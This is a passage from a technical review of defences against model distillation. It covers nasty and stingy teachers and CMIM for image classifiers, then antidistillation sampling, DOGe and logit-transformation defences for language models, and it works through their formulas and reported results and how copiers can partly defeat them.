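Their headline improvement of "upto 68.63%" is in percentage points and comes from a single MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100. That student scored 3.03% when it learned from the nasty teacher by ordinary distillation and 71.66% with one of the new methods. It scored 68.90% with no teacher and 72.22% with a normal one. Most of the 68.63 points therefore only brought the student back to its score without a teacher. Copying the nasty teacher added 2.76 points beyond that, or 83% of the gain from a normal teacher.

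A student whose training had not collapsed gives a better idea of what the methods do. ShuffleNetV2 on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 teacher, scored:

| How the student trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 71.4 |
| Normal teacher | 74.4 |
| Nasty teacher, ordinary distillation | 63.7 |
| Nasty teacher, better of the two new methods | 75.2 |

Jandial and colleagues tested their two methods on 13 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, and in every combination at least one method beat the undistilled baseline. In several, it also beat distillation from a normal teacher, but they searched for good settings for their own methods and used fixed ones for the comparison, which probably favoured their methods. One of the methods also helped students that had no correct labels or no images.

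MobileNetV2's collapse seems to depend on how the copier trains as well as on the teacher. On CIFAR-10, with nasty ResNet-18 teachers built to the same settings, Kundu and colleagues' ordinary MobileNetV2 scored 88.1% and Jandial and colleagues' scored 31.7%. Kundu's group softened the outputs at a temperature of 4, while Jandial's used 20. Their learning rates also differed, so the temperature may not be the only cause. A copier whose student scored as low as 31.7% would surely try another setting.

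Jandial and colleagues also proposed a better defence. They expected more false peaks to do more harm to a student's training, so they produced extra ones by training a network to differ in its outputs from an existing nasty teacher. On CIFAR-100 this lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 63.2% to 54.0%, while the teacher's fell from 77.4% to 75.4%. To check whether the student did worse only because its teacher was less accurate, they stopped training an ordinary nasty teacher early, at 76.2%. Its student scored 63.0%, so the extra peaks did matter. They reported results for the improved defence only against ordinary distillation, not against the two methods that had beaten the original.

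### What "undistillable" covers

Ma, Chen and colleagues had shown that one standard way of learning from soft labels failed, along with some variations on it. Calling a teacher "undistillable" is a stronger claim. In *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, Yang and Ye (2024) defined a teacher as distillable if some distillation method produces a student more accurate than the same student trained alone with label smoothing. Label smoothing means training on the correct class but spreading a little of the target probability over the others. It is a fair baseline because it takes little extra computation and needs no teacher, so a copier who can't beat it has no reason to query the teacher.

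By that definition, failed attempts can never prove that a teacher is undistillable, because a single successful method would refute the claim. Yang and Ye found that nasty teachers resisted the best existing methods on this stricter test, then introduced a method that overcame the teachers' resistance.

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, tested seven distillation methods against a range of defences. They also built their own defence, CMIM, which trains the network to output nearly the same probabilities for every picture in a class, at any temperature. If all BMWs get the same soft label, the label contains no information about the particular BMW, so learning from it is much like label smoothing. The table shows how many percentage points the best of the seven students scored above or below the label-smoothing student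 on CIFAR-100.

| Teacher and student | Nasty | Stingy | CMIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VGG11 | +1.50 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | +0.18 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-50, VGG11 | +0.09 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | +0.50 | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Formally, the nasty and stingy teachers are distillable and the CMIM teachers passed every test. In practice, most of these margins are too small to matter to a copier, and a lead of 0.02 points is weak evidence. Jandial and colleagues' success also looks less secure here. Of their two methods, Ye and colleagues included one, which did not beat label smoothing in any of these four pairings with a nasty teacher, though it beat it in one of two on Tiny-ImageNet.

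The defences also did less harm in later tests. Yilmaz and Keles had reported 54.2% accuracy for a ResNet-18 that learned from a stingy ResNet-50 by ordinary distillation, whereas Ye and colleagues reported 79.0% for the same pair of architectures, slightly better than label smoothing. Different training settings are the most likely explanation, and if so, much of the damage attributed to these teachers was avoidable.

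Teachers trained with CMIM have the best claim so far to being undistillable, and they were slightly more accurate than normally trained ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. Their definition also assumes that the copier already has the correct labels. Someone with only unlabelled pictures could still use a CMIM teacher to label them accurately.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers whose full probabilities the copier can see, so we can infer little from it about a copier who has the network's weights. Ma, Chen and colleagues found that nasty training mainly changed the last layer and left the features beneath it looking normal, so anyone who could read those features could probably avoid the distortion. A student's failure is also not always evidence that the defence worked. In one of Kundu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary student with no images and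 only the teacher's outputs scored 21.0% when it learned from a nasty ResNet-50, but just 22.1% when it learned from a normal one. Skeptical students scored 79.9% with the nasty teacher and 80.7% with the normal one.

### Why a fixed distortion can be undone

A defender trains a nasty teacher once. After release, its weights are fixed, so the distortion follows a fixed pattern and the same picture always produces the same output. An imitator can therefore train a student, test it on held-back labelled pictures, change something and try again as often as needed. The defender can respond only by releasing a new model. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026) argues that researchers should judge defences against students that adapt in this way.

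Ye and colleagues explain the older defences' failure in similar terms. They measured how much a teacher's outputs vary between pictures of the same class, which is what a student can learn beyond the label. With the older defences, much of this variation remained at some temperatures, so an imitator only had to find one of those temperatures.

A student can recover only what the output contains, and the stingy teacher deletes most of the scores. But any teacher that stays accurate must give the right top answer, which is all the label-only student of the previous section needs. Changing the distortion between queries would make it harder to learn, but a copier can average much of that variation away by repeating queries, as Wang and colleagues found with random noise.

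### Services that return only text

A nasty teacher works through output probabilities that the copier can see and soften. A chatbot that returns only text reveals just the chosen token at each step. Suppose the three classes in the BMW example were candidates for the next word. If the service always picks the likeliest, it writes "BMW" every time, as an undefended model would, and the copier never sees the false peak at "carrot". If it picks at random according to the probabilities, "carrot" turns up about one time in twenty, and ordinary users see it too. In either case, the copier can't apply a temperature to a finished word, so can't recreate the near-tie that did the damage at a temperature of 20.

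The classifier defence distorted a part of the output that most users never looked at. A student that sees only text learns from the same words the user reads, so to affect it a defender has to change which words the model writes. Ye and colleagues hope to extend their method to language models, among other systems.

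## How does antidistillation sampling choose tokens, and how well did it work?

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, changes how a language model chooses each token. It raises the probability of tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them, and lowers the probability of tokens that would help it. The teacher's weights stay the same. This is difficult because the defender needs to know how training on each candidate token would affect a student, and there may be more than 100,000 candidates at every step. Most of the method is a shortcut for estimating all of those effects together.

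### The effect of training on one token

A model with weights $\theta$ gives the token $x_{t+1}$ probability $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta)$ after the text $x_{1:t}$. The teacher has weights $\theta_T$ and the defender's proxy student has weights $\theta_P$. To measure how well the proxy does the task the defender wants to protect, Savani and colleagues use its negative log-likelihood on a set of held-out examples, $\ell(\theta_P)$. This loss is lower when the proxy gives those examples higher probability.

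Suppose the teacher writes a particular token and someone trains the proxy on it. One step of gradient descent moves the proxy's weights to

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $h$ is the gradient, with respect to the proxy's weights, of the log-probability that the proxy gives the token. The proxy is now slightly more likely to write that token in that position. The step also changes its loss on the held-out task:

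$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, training on the token made the proxy worse at the task, so the defender wants the teacher to output that token more often.

Calculating $\Delta$ directly is impractical. For each token the teacher writes, the defender would have to take every candidate token, compute its gradient, and then evaluate the loss on held-out data, which may be a large dataset. Two facts from calculus make the calculation manageable.

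The first is that for a very small step, the change in the loss is proportional to $\eta$. Dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{\eta} = \bigl\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\bigr\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when training on the token moves the proxy's weights in a direction that raises the held-out loss. Mazeika and colleagues maximised the same kind of inner product in their defence for classifiers, but with an arbitrary direction in place of $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$.

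This avoids evaluating the held-out loss repeatedly. Its gradient, $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, is the same for every token, so the defender computes it once and stores it. The other gradient differs between candidate tokens, so it would still have to be computed separately for each one.

The second fact is that an inner product is symmetric. The formula above gives the rate at which the held-out loss changes as the weights move in the direction that favours a token. It also gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move along $g$. So the defender doesn't have to train on each token and measure the loss. They can move the weights a little way along $g$ and see which tokens become more likely:

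$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

The dot stands for every token, since one forward pass gives the probabilities of all of them. Because $g$ is the direction in which the proxy's loss rises fastest, $\theta_P+\epsilon g$ gives the weights of a slightly worse copy of the proxy, and $\theta_P-\epsilon g$ gives those of a slightly better one. A token scores high if the worse copy is more likely to generate it than the better copy is. The defender makes both copies before the service starts, and then needs only one forward pass through each copy per token.

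A made-up proxy with only two weights shows that the two calculations agree. Let $g = (2, -1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and suppose the teacher is about to begin its solution to the problem of Betty's wallet. There are three candidates for the first token:

| Token | Gradient of its log-probability | Inner product with $g$ | Probability, worse copy | Probability, better copy | $\hat\Delta$ from the copies |
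|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | −1 |
| Alright | (0.5, −1) | 2 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 2 |
| Betty | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

For "Alright", the last column is $\ln(0.255/0.245)/0.02$, which is 2. Savani and colleagues call $\hat\Delta$ a penalty, but a positive value makes a token more likely.

The first version of their paper, from April 2025, compared the worse copy with the unaltered proxy. In this example, that formula gives −1.01, 1.99 and −0.01, so the later formula, which uses a copy on each side of the proxy, is a little more accurate.

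### From penalties to words

The teacher then samples its next token from an adjusted distribution:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\Bigr)$$

$Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. At $\lambda = 0$, the teacher samples tokens as it normally would.

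At a temperature of 1, the rule multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by $e^{\lambda\hat\Delta}$ and rescales. Suppose the teacher would normally begin with "First" 60% of the time, "Alright" 30% and "Betty" 10%. With $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Penalty | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Alright | 0.3 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
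| Betty | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

"Alright" has overtaken "First". Any of the three can begin a correct solution, so this change costs the user next to nothing.

When the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, the same penalties change its probabilities much less. Suppose the teacher has written "100 − 95 =" and gives "5" a probability of 0.98, with 0.015 and 0.005 on two wrong tokens. With penalties of −1, 2 and 0, the probability of "5" falls only to 0.93. Over a long solution, however, these small drops add up. If a solution contained ten such steps, the teacher would get them all right 82% of the time without the defence and 48% with it.

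Savani and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the teacher's most likely tokens even more likely before the penalties apply. The defence then lowers the chance of getting all ten steps right only from 99% to 96%, while the probability of "Alright" still rises from 0.23 to 0.57. The low temperature therefore protects the steps where the teacher strongly favours one token, and the defence can still change the others.

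Real traces follow the same pattern. Libon and colleagues found that the defence changed which token was most probable more often when the teacher was uncertain. Many of the changes came at the start of a trace or between paragraphs, where the teacher has many reasonable ways to continue.

The exponential form of the rule also has a justification. Allouah treats the problem as a game in which the teacher makes its outputs as useless as possible to a student, subject to a fixed limit on their average KL divergence from its normal outputs. The best solution multiplies the normal probability of each output by an exponential of its harm to the student. With the inner product above as the measure of harm, this is essentially the rule of Savani and colleagues. The proof covers whole responses, but antidistillation sampling applies the rule one token at a time.

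### What the derivation simplifies

The penalty is based on one small training step on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights. A real copier takes many steps on batches of whole traces, and the gradients change along the way. The penalty also ignores what the teacher will write next, so a token that looks harmful on its own may lead into a sentence that teaches the student well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the method as greedy for a similar reason. Ideally, a defender would choose the whole training set to make the finished student as bad as possible, but antidistillation sampling tries to maximise the harm from each output separately.

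Keeping $g$ fixed probably helps the small effects add up. Every token in every response pushes the proxy towards the same region of worse weights, so the pushes should mostly reinforce each other, as they seemed to in Mazeika and colleagues' defence for classifiers.

The defender must also choose $\epsilon$, the distance between each copy and the original proxy. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the straight-line approximation breaks down. If it is too small, rounding can erase the changes to the weights and ruin the result, because these models store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Savani and colleagues compared the approximation with exact derivatives on GPT-2 Large, which was small enough for the exact calculation to fit in memory. Over a range of intermediate values of $\epsilon$, the approximate and exact penalties pointed in nearly the same direction.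 The best value depends on the model, so they recommend finding it separately for each one. Their main experiments used 0.01.

They also ran the whole defence on GSM8K with exact derivatives, using 32-bit numbers, and found that the approximation could do better than the exact version. This is slightly odd if the defender wants the exact derivative. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a copier's training moves the weights a noticeable distance, so a penalty measured over a noticeable distance predicts the effects of that training better than one measured at a single point.

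### The experiments

Savani and colleagues' main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The method adds the proxy's penalties to the teacher's log-probabilities token by token, so the teacher and proxy must share a tokenizer, as Qwen models do. The student can use a different one because the copier only has the finished text.

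For each benchmark, the researchers set aside 30% of the training problems to calculate $\ell$ and its gradient. The teacher answered the rest, and they fine-tuned the student on its answers using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then evaluated both teacher and student on test problems.

The scoring uses answer forcing. Once a model has finished or run out of space, the experimenters add the words "Final Answer" and the opening of a box, and the model fills in the box using at most 32 more tokens. This gives a fair score to a model that has worked out the answer but not stated it in the expected form. However, the teacher's accuracy can also stay high when the text before the box has gone badly wrong, a problem users would notice.

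Savani and colleagues compared pairs of students whose teachers were equally accurate. In each pair, one teacher used antidistillation sampling and the other was undefended but sampled at a raised temperature.

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling at low strength reduced the student's accuracy from 65% to 56% and the teacher's from 90% to 89%. At higher strengths, the teacher lost more accuracy for each point the student lost. In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues describe the tradeoff as a 30-point drop in student accuracy for a 15-point drop in the teacher's.

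On MMLU, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy from 52% with temperature sampling to as low as 40%, with a 4% loss of teacher accuracy. The student still scored well above chance.

The slides also compare the three benchmarks at a 5% loss of teacher accuracy. The student lost about 20% on one, 10% on another and 3% on the third, labelled "Hard task, academic scale". The third is presumably MATH, where a student of this size doesn't learn much even from good traces, so there is little gain to remove.

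Temperature sampling was far less effective. Zico Kolter, who developed antidistillation sampling with Savani and colleagues, said in an April 2025 talk that a teacher noisy enough to get half its answers wrong still produced useful training material.

### How much the copier keeps

Whether these drops are large enough to deter copying depends on the student's accuracy before distillation. One slide shows that, compared with no training, one student gained 30% from temperature-sampled traces and another lost 6% from antidistilled ones. If those are percentage points on GSM8K, the baseline was around 30% to 35%. The student that fell from 65% to 56% would then have kept roughly seven-tenths of what it would have gained from an undefended teacher. In that case, a provider that gave up only one point of accuracy would have made copying less rewarding but still well worth doing.

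Savani and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy had to fall to about 70% before its traces left the student below the baseline, whereas with temperature sampling it had to fall to 20%. This is the most impressive evidence for the method, because the teacher still solves most of the problems and the copier would have done better not to collect the answers. But a teacher that falls from 90% to 70% makes three times as many mistakes. In his talk, Kolter called this a large hit to accuracy and said the method was "not a practical approach yet".

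The choice of baseline is debatable. Savani and colleagues gave the untrained student worked examples in its prompt. When Allouah tested the same Llama model before any training, it scored 0.76% on GSM8K, and training it on questions and answers with no working raised that only to 3.43%. Students of a defended teacher scored 34% in the same series of experiments, so by that measure the defended traces were very useful to the student. Much of the difference probably comes from learning to set out an answer, which worked examples can also teach, so Savani's higher baseline seems fairer for a copier who knows how to prompt a model. On MATH, the comparison favours the defence even without worked examples in the baseline, because training on defended traces gave 9.0%, compared with 11.25% for training on questions and answers alone.

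### Other teams' results

Other researchers repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same three models and got similar results against a passive student. Libon and colleagues trained their student on answers to 5,231 problems. They found that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%, to below the undistilled baseline. Temperature sampling hardly affected the student over the same range of teacher accuracy.

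Allouah repeated each test three times with different random seeds and reported the averages. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the passive student and for the original experiments.

| Experiment | Teacher, undefended → defended | Student, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues, GSM8K | 90 → 89 | 65 → 56 |
| Allouah, GSM8K | 87 → 82 | 57 → 34 |
| Allouah, MATH | 61.8 → 61.2 | 15.2 → 9.0 |

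The reproduction on GSM8K lowered the student's accuracy more than the earliest version of the method did. In Kolter's talk, the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%, with the teacher at 80%. The newer penalty formula could explain the improvement, as could differences in training. On MATH, the teacher lost about half a point with the defence, while the student lost about two-fifths of its accuracy. That is a very good trade-off, though the student lost only six points because its accuracy was so low without the defence.

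### Shuffling the penalties

A sceptic could argue that the proxy is unnecessary because any disturbance to the teacher's probabilities might spoil its traces for a student, as long as it was large enough and left the final answers mostly intact. Raising the temperature is a poor test of this idea because it disturbs the probabilities differently, flattening all of them together.

Savani and colleagues therefore built a control from the method's own penalties. At each step they calculated the penalties, then shuffled them between tokens and flipped their signs at random. The altered penalties were the same sizes as before and still made the teacher less predictable than usual, but they no longer favoured tokens that would harm the proxy. In the example above, the penalties of −1, 2 and 0 might become 0, 1 and −2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three probabilities would then be 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03.

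At the same teacher accuracy, the real penalties harmed the student more than the shuffled ones, so the proxy's extra computation does provide useful information about individual tokens. Matching teacher accuracy matters because, with the same $\lambda$, shuffling could move a large penalty from a word the teacher would never use onto one it was about to write, and the control would then damage the teacher more than the defence does.

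The control doesn't show why the chosen tokens harm the student. They might teach it bad reasoning, or they might just be strange words that a worse model would be more likely to produce. In the second case, the student learns to write strange words, which then disrupt its reasoning. The difference matters because someone copying the model can delete strange words much more easily than they can repair bad reasoning.

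### From the proxy to the real student

Savani and colleagues checked whether the harm carried over from the proxy to the Llama student. As the student trained on defended traces, its loss on them fell, but its loss on the held-out task rose.

The first curve shows that the Llama student learned its training material, so its poor performance was not due to a failure to learn, as it was for some students of nasty teachers. As the student got better at predicting the traces, it got worse at predicting good solutions. The penalty was meant to have this effect, which here occurred in a different model family.

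The curves alone are limited evidence, because a student that overfits by memorising its training text will also predict new text less well. A higher held-out loss also need not mean worse reasoning, since a student that has picked up odd phrasing will assign clean solutions low probability even if it can still do the arithmetic. However, the accuracy results and the shuffled control suggest that overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since students of equally accurate teachers had different results.

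Savani and colleagues also used Qwen models as both teacher and student, then Llama models as both, with broadly similar results. In another test, they used a smaller proxy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the Llama student.

A provider that changed the proxy would have to tune $\lambda$ again and recheck the teacher's accuracy. When Allouah replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with the 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept the same $\lambda$, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.42%. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.027 brought it back to 81.56%. This is probably because the penalties are made of the proxy's gradients, which can be much larger in one model than in another, so the same $\lambda$ can have a much stronger effect with one proxy than with another.

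The same problem makes published settings hard to compare. The first version of the method lowered the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 82% with a $\lambda$ of about 0.0025, while Allouah used 0.052 to reach the same accuracy with the later version. The reproduction in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) worked best with $\lambda = 0.0868$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a tenth of the $\epsilon$ in the main experiments. Javaheri and colleagues used $\lambda$ values of 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18 for low, medium and high strength. They kept the usual 3-billion-parameter proxy, although their teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters and their student 0.5 billion.

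### Small models, known tasks and a passive student

The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters and had itself been distilled from a much larger one. A company copying a leading model would probably train something bigger than a 3-billion-parameter Llama, perhaps with a different architecture and much more data. The harm carried over from one 3-billion-parameter model to another, which is encouraging but gives little idea of what would happen if the student were ten times larger than the proxy. The provider could use a larger proxy, but would have to run two copies of it for every token.

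The traces were also short. The published code limits them to 1,024 tokens by default, whereas a reasoning model may write tens of thousands on a hard problem. It isn't clear whether longer traces would help the defence. They would give it more places to insert harmful tokens, but they would also give the teacher more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the trace.

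All three benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, and the defender always knew which task to protect. The held-out problems that determined $g$ came from the same benchmark as the problems the copier collected and the problems in the student's final test. A real provider answers questions about programming, law and much else, and can't be sure which abilities a copier wants. Savani and colleagues point out that $\ell$ can cover any ability the provider chooses, including several at once. But a gradient averaged over many tasks might push less strongly against each one, and these experiments don't measure how much protection would remain.

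Finally, the student in the original experiments trained once on every trace, unedited, including those with wrong answers and obvious nonsense. Kolter said in his talk that he was sure people could get round the defence by filtering the text. Both Allouah and Libon's team have since found that students recover much of the lost accuracy when their trainers clean or reweight the traces.

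## Can resistance be trained into a language model instead of computed at each token?

Antidistillation sampling runs two copies of a proxy student for every token the teacher generates, which adds computation to every query. Nasty teachers avoided this because the defender trained the distortion into the classifier once. Three groups have since tried something similar with language models. Two of them protect the text, and the third protects the token probabilities that some services return.

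### Retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, fine-tuned only the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for each token. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a training text, the loss is

$$L_t = -\ln p_t(y_t)\;-\;\lambda\,m_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t^{(2)}\,\|\,r_{i,t}^{(2)}\bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's answers, which keeps the new teacher accurate. The second pushes the new teacher's probabilities $p$ away from those of $N$ frozen proxy students $r_i$, with both softened at a temperature of 2. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, but according to the text, training maximises the divergence.) The nasty teacher's loss had the same form, but used a frozen copy of the teacher instead of DOGe's proxies.

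The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so only the reasoning is pushed away from the proxies. Some models mark where their reasoning ends. For the others, Li and colleagues searched for phrases such as "The answer is". The same layer produces every token, so what it learns from the reasoning still affects the answer despite the mask, and the first term has to correct for that.

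Training took only 100 steps. In the main experiment, the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Savani and colleagues used, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the training questions came from GSM8K. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed. ARC contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
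|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

If these results hold up, DOGe works far better than antidistillation sampling, since the teacher performs almost as well as before and the students are badly damaged even on subjects that the defensive training never covered. But the baseline for the students' drops is unclear. Li and colleagues give it as the untrained student in their chart's caption and as a student of the undefended teacher in their text. If the caption is right, the students ended up worse than before distillation, but the chart doesn't show how much of the harm came from the defence, because training a small model on long reasoning traces might by itself make it worse at short multiple-choice questions.

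The 39-point drop is also suspiciously large. Li and colleagues describe it as roughly a fivefold fall, which implies that Gemma's accuracy went from about 49% to about 10%. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. A student that scores half of that has probably stopped giving answers in a format the scoring program can parse, which a copier could fix much more easily than bad reasoning.

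### Why the weight is hard to set

Li and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.00003. At 0.00001 the defence gave only modest protection, and at 0.0001 both teacher and student accuracy fell to nearly zero. They list having to search for a good value as one of the method's limitations.

The form of the loss helps to explain this. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and the easiest way to raise it is to output something to which the proxy gives almost no probability. Take again the first word of the solution to the problem of Betty's wallet. The teacher gave "First", "Alright" and "Betty" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the proxy gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.07. If the teacher swaps its probabilities for "First" and "Alright", which would do the user no harm, the divergence rises to 0.28. If it instead moves 5% of its probability to a nonsense word that the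 proxy gives one chance in a million, the divergence rises to 0.56. Softening at a temperature of 2 increases the nonsense word's advantage over the swap.

Only the fine-tuning term limits this. In the outputs that Li and colleagues present as typical, the teacher reasons coherently but adds expressions of doubt and needless checks. They also show a failure they call rare, in which the reasoning mixes languages and breaks down but the final answer is still correct.

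### The assumption behind DOGe's theorem

Li and colleagues state a theorem that students of a DOGe teacher will perform significantly worse than students of a teacher trained with the first term alone. It depends on an assumption, which they call proxy representativeness, that moving the teacher away from the proxies produces reasoning that unseen students will also find hard to learn from. This assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and they support it only with their own experiments. The theorem also does not quantify the harm, so it adds little to what the experiments show.

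The reasoning from the assumption to the conclusion also has a gap. A teacher is useful to a student because it differs from the student, but Li and colleagues treat the proxy's predictions as good training material and anything very different from them as worse. Suppose the proxy, after "100 − 95 =", gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.4. A teacher with the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero. One that gave "5" a probability of 0.98 would have a divergence of 0.42, even though it would help the student learn to subtract. The loss therefore rewards a teacher for correcting the proxy's predictions as well as for corrupting them. Antidistillation sampling avoids this problem by scoring each token according to its estimated effect on the proxy's performance.

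Li and colleagues first aimed to choose the teacher's weights to maximise its performance minus a multiple of the student's, after the student has trained as well as it can on the teacher's outputs. *Hiding in Plain Sight* also describes this problem in its account of DOGe. Solving it directly would mean training a new student every time the teacher changed. DOGe instead uses proxy students that are not trained, so its loss can't measure whether training on the altered text harms a student.

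The best evidence for the assumption is that Llama and Gemma students did worse even though every proxy was a Qwen model. Li and colleagues also found that adding a second proxy changed the results by less than one point. They concluded that one is enough, but both proxies were Qwen3 models, so the second may just have added little new information.

Other teams had less success with DOGe. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, ran the official code as a comparison for their own defence. Some runs cut the teacher's score to about 31%. The usable runs left it at 83% to 87%, but their students scored 55% to 57%, up from 43.5% before distillation, so the defended traces were still good training material.

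*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that a student of a strongly defended DOGe teacher reached 91% with answer forcing. The teacher's responses degenerated badly towards the end, but the student could learn from the intact early part. The defence spoiled the text more for users than for the student. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tested a similar defence on models that grade other models' answers. It reports that measured accuracy changed by at most 0.007 with a small Qwen model, and concludes that the defence had little influence on copying.

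### Removing information from the probabilities

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, considered a copier who can see the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Their aim was to leave the right token on top and remove whatever else the probabilities reveal about the text that came before it. The measure of this is conditional mutual information:

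$$I(X;Z\mid Y) = H(X\mid Y) - H(X\mid Z,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and the text so far, $Y$ is the correct next token, $Z$ is the teacher's logits, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula takes the uncertainty about $X$ when only $Y$ is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when $Z$ is also known. The difference is the information about $X$ that the logits provide beyond the correct token, which is also what a student gains from soft labels over ordinary training.

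Ye and colleagues had already used the idea for image classifiers, in the CMIM training method that produced the most resistant teachers of that kind. Their version is easier to calculate because it depends on the output probabilities:

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(q_X\,\|\,s_Y)\bigr]$$

$\hat Y$ is a label drawn at random from the model's probabilities $q_X$, and $s_Y$ is the average of those probabilities over all inputs with the same correct answer. The quantity is zero when inputs with the same correct answer all get the same probabilities.

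Take two unfinished sentences, "They picnicked on the river" and "She paid the cheque into the", and suppose that "bank" is the correct next word in both. A teacher might give these probabilities:

| Sentence | bank | bed | account |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cheque | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A student can learn from the runners-up that the two banks are different things. The conditional mutual information here is about 0.02. If the teacher returned the average both times, that value would be zero and "bank" would still come first, but the student would no longer learn the difference.

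Ye and colleagues trained the whole classifier to reduce this quantity at whatever temperature made it largest. In the CIFAR-100 classes they plotted for an ordinary network, it peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4. The method also worked on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where one student reached 70.7% accuracy with the best of seven distillation methods, compared with 70.9% with label smoothing and no teacher.

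Fang and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and multiplied its logits by a learned matrix, $Z' = MZ$. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a full matrix would be enormous, so they used $M = I + AB$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank 32. This adds about 0.1% to the model's number of weights.

They prove that $I(X;Z'\mid Y)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z\mid Y)$. This rules out an increase in information but doesn't ensure that matrix transformations reduce it, although they say it does. A matrix of this form almost always has an inverse, and when it does, the two quantities are equal, because anyone who knew the matrix could multiply by the inverse to recover the original logits. If anything protects the teacher, it is that the copier doesn't know the matrix and the student learns badly from the altered logits.

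The training loss aims at the student's learning more directly:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\cos(g, g')$$

The first term keeps the correct token's probability high. In the second, $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients that a proxy student would get from the original and altered logits, and training turns $g'$ away from $g$. Fang and colleagues' matrix turned the gradient by about 102 degrees, compared with about 25 degrees for Orekondy and colleagues' similar defence for image classifiers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof linking this term to mutual information.

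The defence reduced a Qwen2.5-7B teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 80.9% to 79.8%, and a Llama-3.1-8B teacher's from 56.0% to 54.4%. Fang and colleagues tried four ways of learning from the logits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best one in each case, since a copier could try all four. These copiers already had correct worked solutions to the training problems, so the first results column shows their accuracy without the teacher.

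| Student | Solutions only | With undefended logits | With defended logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
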